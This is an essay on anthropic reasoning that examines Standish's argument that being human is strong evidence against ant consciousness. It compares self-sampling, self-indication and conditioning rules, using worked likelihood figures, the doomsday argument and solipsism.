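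Another way to avoid a sharp boundary is to let observers count by degrees. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that you reason as if your present observer-moment were randomly selected, with each moment's chance of selection proportional to how much experience it contains. He compares this to the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans. A creature with barely any experience would then count for almost nothing, whereas under the ordinary rule it counts as much as a person.

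If an ant has w times as much experience as a person, the likelihood ratio becomes

1 + 2.4 million × w

When w is 1, this is the original head count. When w is one in 2.4 million, the ratio is only 2.

Someone in the 2010 debate suggested weighting by number of neurons. This gives ants more weight than one might expect, because they have far more neurons per kilogram than people do, as *small animals have enormous brains for their size* points out. With the commonly quoted figures of 250,000 neurons for an ant and 86 billion for a person, the ratio is about 8, which would lower a 50% prior for ant consciousness to 11%. With the debate's figure of 10,000 neurons per ant, the ratio is only 1.3.

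The same person thought that what matters is how much information a brain can store, which might grow as fast as the square of the number of neurons. In that case the ratio is 1.00002 even with 250,000 neurons per ant, and we can infer nothing useful about ants from being human. Pereira admits that nobody has a workable measure of the size of a mind, but suggests that the one in integrated information theory might do.

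Experiences may not add up in this way. Another participant doubted that a million bats' experiences amount to one person's unless something connects them. Someone else suggested that an ant colony might count as one mind, in which case we would count colonies instead of ants.

*Disproving The Self-Sampling Assumption Using Horrifying Human Lobster Combos* gives three replies to the idea that membership in the reference class comes in degrees. One is that with enough part-lobsters, even a slight difference in weight would force you to overrule the scientists. This is wrong if the weights change smoothly, because however many creatures there are, your chance of being human changes only by about the ratio of the two weights, which is almost exactly 1.

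A better reply is that the weight must rise above zero at some point, and a large enough number of creatures just above that point would still outweigh humanity. The remaining objection is that degrees of membership sound made up. It is hard to know what it would mean that you could have been a chimpanzee, but only 5% as much as you could have been another human.

Using the weighted rule to learn about ants raises another problem. Pereira adopts the rule because he thinks many animals are conscious and wants humans to be typical anyway. Standish gives every conscious being equal weight and concludes that most animals are not conscious. Both views make it unsurprising that you are human, so being human isn't evidence for one over the other. Pereira also argues that conscious superintelligent AI would have so much experience that humans would again be atypical, and he takes this as evidence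 that such AI will probably never exist.

### From "outside the class" to "not conscious"

If the calculation shows that ants are outside the reference class, Standish still relies on a definition to conclude that they are not conscious. In *Ants Are Not Conscious*, he says that the class must consist of conscious entities, uses this to define consciousness, and then takes the class to include all conscious entities.

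In 2008 a critic asked why members of the reference class had to be conscious. The critic argued that a mainframe computer with no conscious experience could reason that it is made of silicon, and that the laws of nature must therefore allow silicon atoms to form. Standish answered that the computer would only be making marks on paper that meant nothing to it, and that the people reading them would supply the argument.

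That is a reason to exclude unconscious things from the class, but Standish also needs a reason to include every conscious thing. A class limited to introspective beings would have only conscious members, but an ant outside it could still feel pain.

Standish says readers can take his paper to be about what belongs in the anthropic reference class rather than about consciousness. On that reading, someone who thinks an injured ant suffers can accept his conclusion.

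## Does the ant case refute self-sampling and the doomsday argument?

Standish treats his argument as a discovery about ants. Anyone who finds the discovery unbelievable can turn it against the rule he used:

1. You should reason as if you were a random sample from your reference class (SSA).
2. Your reference class contains every conscious being.
3. Ants outnumber people by 2.4 million to one.
4. So your being human counts against ant consciousness by a factor of 2.4 million.
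5. Nobody can get evidence that strong about ant minds by counting ants and noticing that they are human.

Step 4 follows from the first three and conflicts with step 5, so steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 can't all be true. Nobody disputes the count. Standish rejects step 5. Bostrom's flexible reference classes allow him to reject step 2. Others reject step 1, as in the 2008 blog post *Another checkmark in front of the “antrhopic reasoning is whack”*, which discusses Standish's paper.

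Standish replied in the comments that this verdict was possible, "But only if you believe ants are truly conscious." But you can think ants are 50% likely to be conscious and still find it absurd that counting ants should lower that probability to 0.00004%. If a new census found twice as many ants, the factor would double, even though nobody would have learned anything about an ant's nervous system.

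This is awkward for SSA, but it is not a contradiction. Step 5 is an intuition, and ants may have no experience. Even if they do, a sound rule can mislead people in unusual positions. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) defends a relative of SSA with the example of someone from Monaco who knows nothing about the sizes of countries. This person should think Monaco probably has more people than the United States. That is wrong, but the reasoning misleads few people this badly because very few come from places as small as Monaco.

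Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, thinks this kind of defence misses the point. A rule telling people who feel lucky to be 90% confident of heads would be bad because 90% is the wrong confidence given what they know, whether or not they win. So the question is whether being human is such strong evidence, and the reductio doesn't settle that for anyone who doesn't already share the intuition in step 5.

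The statistician Neal (2006) raises a different objection in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He calls the doomsday argument absurd mainly because its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of reference class, and the ant factor also depends on that choice. Bostrom compares choosing a class to choosing a prior. Neal replies that a choice of class, unlike a prior, doesn't express beliefs about the world, so it shouldn't affect them.

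### Solipsism

The same reasoning supports solipsism, a much stranger conclusion. A random conscious being is certain to be you if only you are conscious, but has a 1 in 8.2 billion chance of being you if all humans are conscious. The reasoning therefore multiplies the odds of solipsism by 8.2 billion, or by about 117 billion if the class includes everyone ever born.

*Ants Are Not Conscious* begins by ruling out solipsism. Standish says it is unreasonable to doubt that other humans are conscious, because they are built like us and act like us. So solipsism has a low prior, but the prior would have to be extremely low for solipsism to remain improbable. The factor of 8.2 billion would raise a prior of one in a billion to 89%, and a prior of one in a trillion to 0.8%.

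A better reason for such a low prior is that nothing marks you out in advance as the one conscious person. Suppose you assign a probability of one in a million to exactly one human being conscious. If you didn't know which human you were, you would have to divide that probability among 8.2 billion candidates. Learning who you are multiplies your share by 8.2 billion and eliminates the others, which brings the probability back to one in a million.

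This reply is much weaker in the ant case. Humans stand out in advance by their large brains and their language, so a prior of 10% or 50% for "humans but not ants" is reasonable in a way that 10% for "me but not my neighbour" is not. Someone who thought "only humans are conscious" was just as likely as "only bats are conscious" and other similar hypotheses would still have to divide the prior among them.

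### Why not a person of the far future?

The doomsday argument also starts from SSA and has the same structure. With the earlier totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, the factor is 1,000.

The ant argument is about whether ants, which certainly exist, are conscious, while the doomsday argument is about whether people of the far future, who would almost certainly be conscious, will exist. The arguments also need different reference classes, because the first must include ants and the second must include our descendants.

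One can therefore accept the doomsday argument and reject the ant argument by limiting the reference class to beings capable of introspection. It is harder to accept the ant argument and reject the doomsday argument, because that requires a class that includes ants but not future people. One could count only observers alive today, but Adelstein calls it "strangely parochial" to exclude people just because they are in the future.

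A participant in the 2010 online debate suggested another way to escape the doomsday argument. If animals are in the class, it is less surprising to find yourself early in human history, because future humans would be only a small part of the class anyway. To see how this works, suppose that ants have existed in today's numbers for a hundred million years and live for one year each. That makes about 2 × 10^24 ant lives. The chance of having your human birth rank is then:

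| | Doom Early | Doom Late |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans are conscious | 1 in 2 × 10^11 | 1 in 2 × 10^14 |
| Humans and ants are conscious | 1 in 2 × 10^24 | 1 in 2 × 10^24 |

In the first row, Doom Early is favoured by 1,000 to 1. In the second row, the two hypotheses are favoured practically equally, because 200 trillion people barely change the size of a class that includes so many ants. So if conscious ants belong in the class, the doomsday argument fails.

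The participant went further and suggested that if humanity is not about to end, anthropic reasoning may show that animals are conscious. The table doesn't support that. "Only humans" is still favored by 10 billion to 1 under Doom Late, compared with 10 trillion to 1 under Doom Early. A long human future would therefore make ant consciousness more likely, but still very unlikely. The best-supported combination is that only humans are conscious and that they will die out early, and if Standish is right that ants aren't conscious, only the table's first row remains. He therefore can't use ants to avoid the doomsday argument.

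Brewer and colleagues also find that broader classes lead to more optimistic predictions. But those predictions are about the class as a whole, and a class that includes other animals could last a long time even if humans die out.

### Rules that cancel the ant factor

The Self-Indication Assumption, or SIA, is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist who could be you. Its supporters usually combine it with random sampling. You first multiply the probability of each hypothesis by its number of observers, and then take account of which observer you are. For the ants this gives:

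- Humans only: 8.2 billion × 1 = 8.2 billion
- Humans and ants: 19.8 quadrillion × (8.2 billion ÷ 19.8 quadrillion) = 8.2 billion

The "humans and ants" hypothesis gains a factor of 2.4 million for its extra observers and loses the same factor when you take into account that you are human. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so your view about ants should not change. Neal shows that the size of the reference class always cancels this way, as long as the class includes everyone who could have your evidence. The doomsday argument and the argument for solipsism fail for the same reason.

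Bostrom's objection to SIA is a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher. In it, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a final theory to two. One implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The evidence is evenly balanced, and a simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother running it, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

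Adelstein accepts SIA and thinks its rivals are just as presumptuous. In his counterexample, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us once lived. A philosopher who accepts SSA tells them their data must be wrong, since otherwise we would be unlikely to live so late. Standish tells anyone who studies insect minds something rather similar.

According to Adelstein, a worse problem for SSA is that it can make you confident about chance events that haven't happened yet. For example, suppose a world faces few threats other than a device that will destroy it only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up as 47. If SSA favours early destruction by the doomsday factor of 1,000, it raises the probability of a 47 from 2% to 95%. With SIA the probability stays at 2%. SIA can still make you confident that an unlikely past event produced many observers,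 but we often infer unlikely past events from what exists now.

Adelstein adds that nobody should be certain of SIA, so even its supporters should take the physicists' experiment seriously. A reader of *Disproving The Self-Sampling Assumption Using Horrifying Human Lobster Combos* similarly argued that a supporter of SSA could hold it with 90% confidence and abandon it in the lobster case.

This kind of doubt greatly changes the estimate for ant consciousness. Suppose your prior for ant consciousness is 50%, and you think it equally likely that Standish's rule is right and that being human is no evidence at all. Averaging 0.00004% and 50% gives 25%, so the probability only halves despite the factor of 2.4 million.

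Neal gets results like SIA's without a reference class. His rule, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, is to condition on the fact that somebody exists with all your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but not on the fact that this somebody is you. Each human has a minute chance, ε, of having exactly your memories, so the probability that somebody has them is about 8.2 billion × ε. No ant could have them, so this probability is the same whether or not ants are conscious, and the likelihood ratio is again 1.

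The doomsday argument fails in the same way. Tomasik gives the example of the twelfth human ever born. The chance that a twelfth human has this person's characteristics is the same whether 15 people or 15 million ever live.

Tomasik also describes the main weakness of Neal's rule. In a big enough universe, somebody with your memories is certain to exist whatever the laws of physics are, so you can't use your memories to work out which laws are true. Neal restricts his rule to universes too small for this to happen, but Tomasik is not convinced that ours is that small.

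Neal accepts part of the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning. If two theories agree on the size of the universe, he thinks it is right to favour the one with the higher density of observers, but he thinks we can draw no clear conclusion if they disagree on the size.

### Restoring the sampling step

Brewer and colleagues, a group of statisticians and astronomers, started from Neal's rule but found its conclusions about life in the universe too strong. They developed an alternative that Neal had mentioned briefly, Full Indexical Conditioning, which keeps his existence term and adds a sampling term:

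P(you exist and are selected) = P(you exist) × P(you are selected, given that you exist)

In their example, Alice was born in Wales and has spent her life in a jail cell. She has read about countries but doesn't know their populations. The probability that she exists is proportional to the number of Welsh people, since each has the same tiny chance of being exactly her. If the reference class is everyone in Wales and the United States, the probability that she is the one selected is 1 divided by the two countries' combined population. Multiplying these probabilities gives a likelihood proportional to f, the Welsh share of that population.

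Suppose Alice starts out thinking every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability that Wales is the larger country is then 1/2. After she takes her Welsh birth into account, her probability density for f is 2f, and the probability that Wales is larger rises to 3/4, the area under that density from 1/2 to 1.

Their rule avoids the Presumptuous Philosopher problem. If there are M observers, the probability that Alice exists is M × ε and the probability that she is selected is 1/M, so M cancels and she learns only that there is at least one observer. But the rule brings back both the doomsday argument and the ant factor. The likelihood is now the human share of conscious beings, which is 1 if ants are not conscious and 1 in 2.4 million if they are.

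Brewer and colleagues also claim that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. If Alice widens her class to the whole world, the likelihood becomes the Welsh share of the world's population, which is the Welsh share of the United Kingdom's population multiplied by the United Kingdom's share of the world's. If her priors for those two shares are independent, her conclusion about the Welsh share of the United Kingdom doesn't change. A class smaller than the United Kingdom would give her the wrong answer.

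By this standard, a class without ants is too small for asking what share of conscious beings are human. But that assumes you can regard yourself as selected from a class that includes ants. Brewer and colleagues don't think selection requires an actual lottery. They imagine a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories and can't predict which observer will use it, though the professor could predict that the user won't be an ant.

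They mention ants only in passing and say that being a conscious human is "weak evidence" that humans make up much of the conscious population. The hypothesis that fits best is solipsism, as it is under SSA. "Weak" seems an odd word for a factor in the millions, but the effect depends on the prior for the human share:

| Prior for the human share of conscious beings | Probability that humans are the majority, before | After |
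|---|---|---|
| Every share from 0 to 1 equally likely | 50% | 75% |
| Every factor of ten equally likely, from 1 in 2.4 million up to 1 | 5% | 50% |
| Either 1 or 1 in 2.4 million, equally likely | 50% | 99.99996% |

Under the first prior, the one from the Wales example, the evidence is weak. But that prior gives only about a 1 in 2.4 million chance that the human share is as small as it would be if ants were conscious, so it practically assumes Standish's conclusion. Alice has no idea how many people live in either country, whereas we know roughly how many ants there are but not whether to count them. The third prior fits our situation better, and under it the evidence is as strong as Standish needs.

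### Refusing the random draw

Many people think the argument is wrong to assume that you might have been an ant. A commenter on Pruss's post objected that people cannot be separated from their origins. On this view, you would not have been you if you had had different parents, so you certainly couldn't have been an insect.

Pruss has some sympathy with this, but he worries that it would rule out good arguments too. Suppose he is using DNA evidence to work out whether Darth Vader is his father. Pruss could not have existed with a different father, so one of the two answers is impossible, yet he can sensibly give each a probability. Adelstein makes the same point with someone who believes that everything happens by necessity, who should still suspect cheating if dealt ten royal flushes in a row.

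These replies show that a probability can make sense even when the alternative could not have happened. But the DNA test is evidence because we know how often such tests give each result for fathers and for strangers. In the ant case, the corresponding number comes from SSA itself, so the replies remove an objection to SSA without giving a reason to accept it.

Another of Pruss's commenters argued that being human is surprising only if you ignore everything you know about yourself except that you are conscious. Neal's rule is a precise version of this idea. But Brewer and colleagues also take account of everything you know, and they still get the ant factor because of their sampling term.

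Standish and Jason, his correspondent on the Everything List, disagree about the same term. Jason thinks his own experiences have a probability of 1. This is close to Neal's approach, in which only the existence of the experiences counts.

Jason also thought that self-sampling gives strange results in his thought experiment with two batches of people. A man who learned that he was in the first batch, which was nearly all women, might conclude that the aliens running the experiment would never create the second, or would fill it with men who had no conscious experience. But SSA raises the odds of either conclusion by a factor of only about 2, because the second batch roughly doubles the number of observers. Instead of pointing this out, Standish answered, "I don't think thought experiments work", although Bostrom's case for SSA relies heavily on them.

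dadadarren (2020) makes a more general objection in *Anthropic Reasoning and Perspective-Based Arguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argues that a probability about which observer you are mixes two points of view. You need your own point of view to pick out "I", and a god's-eye view to treat all observers alike. You can use either, but not both in one calculation. He accepts that from the god's-eye view you can ask how likely a randomly chosen conscious being is to be human, but says the answer doesn't apply to you, because you are not a randomly chosen being.

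He does allow probabilities when a real process has placed people where they are. If traffic divides unevenly between two lanes, a driver is more likely to be in the crowded one, and this would be true even if all the other drivers were pigs. The ant case is different because no such process sorted you and the ants into bodies.

This view rules out both the ant argument and the doomsday argument, but it also applies to Bostrom's dungeon. On this view, if nobody assigned the prisoners to their cells, a prisoner's probability of being in a blue cell is undefined, even though ninety of the hundred cells are blue. When another user asked how to choose in situations like this, dadadarren answered that there is no rational choice for someone who cares only about their own interests.
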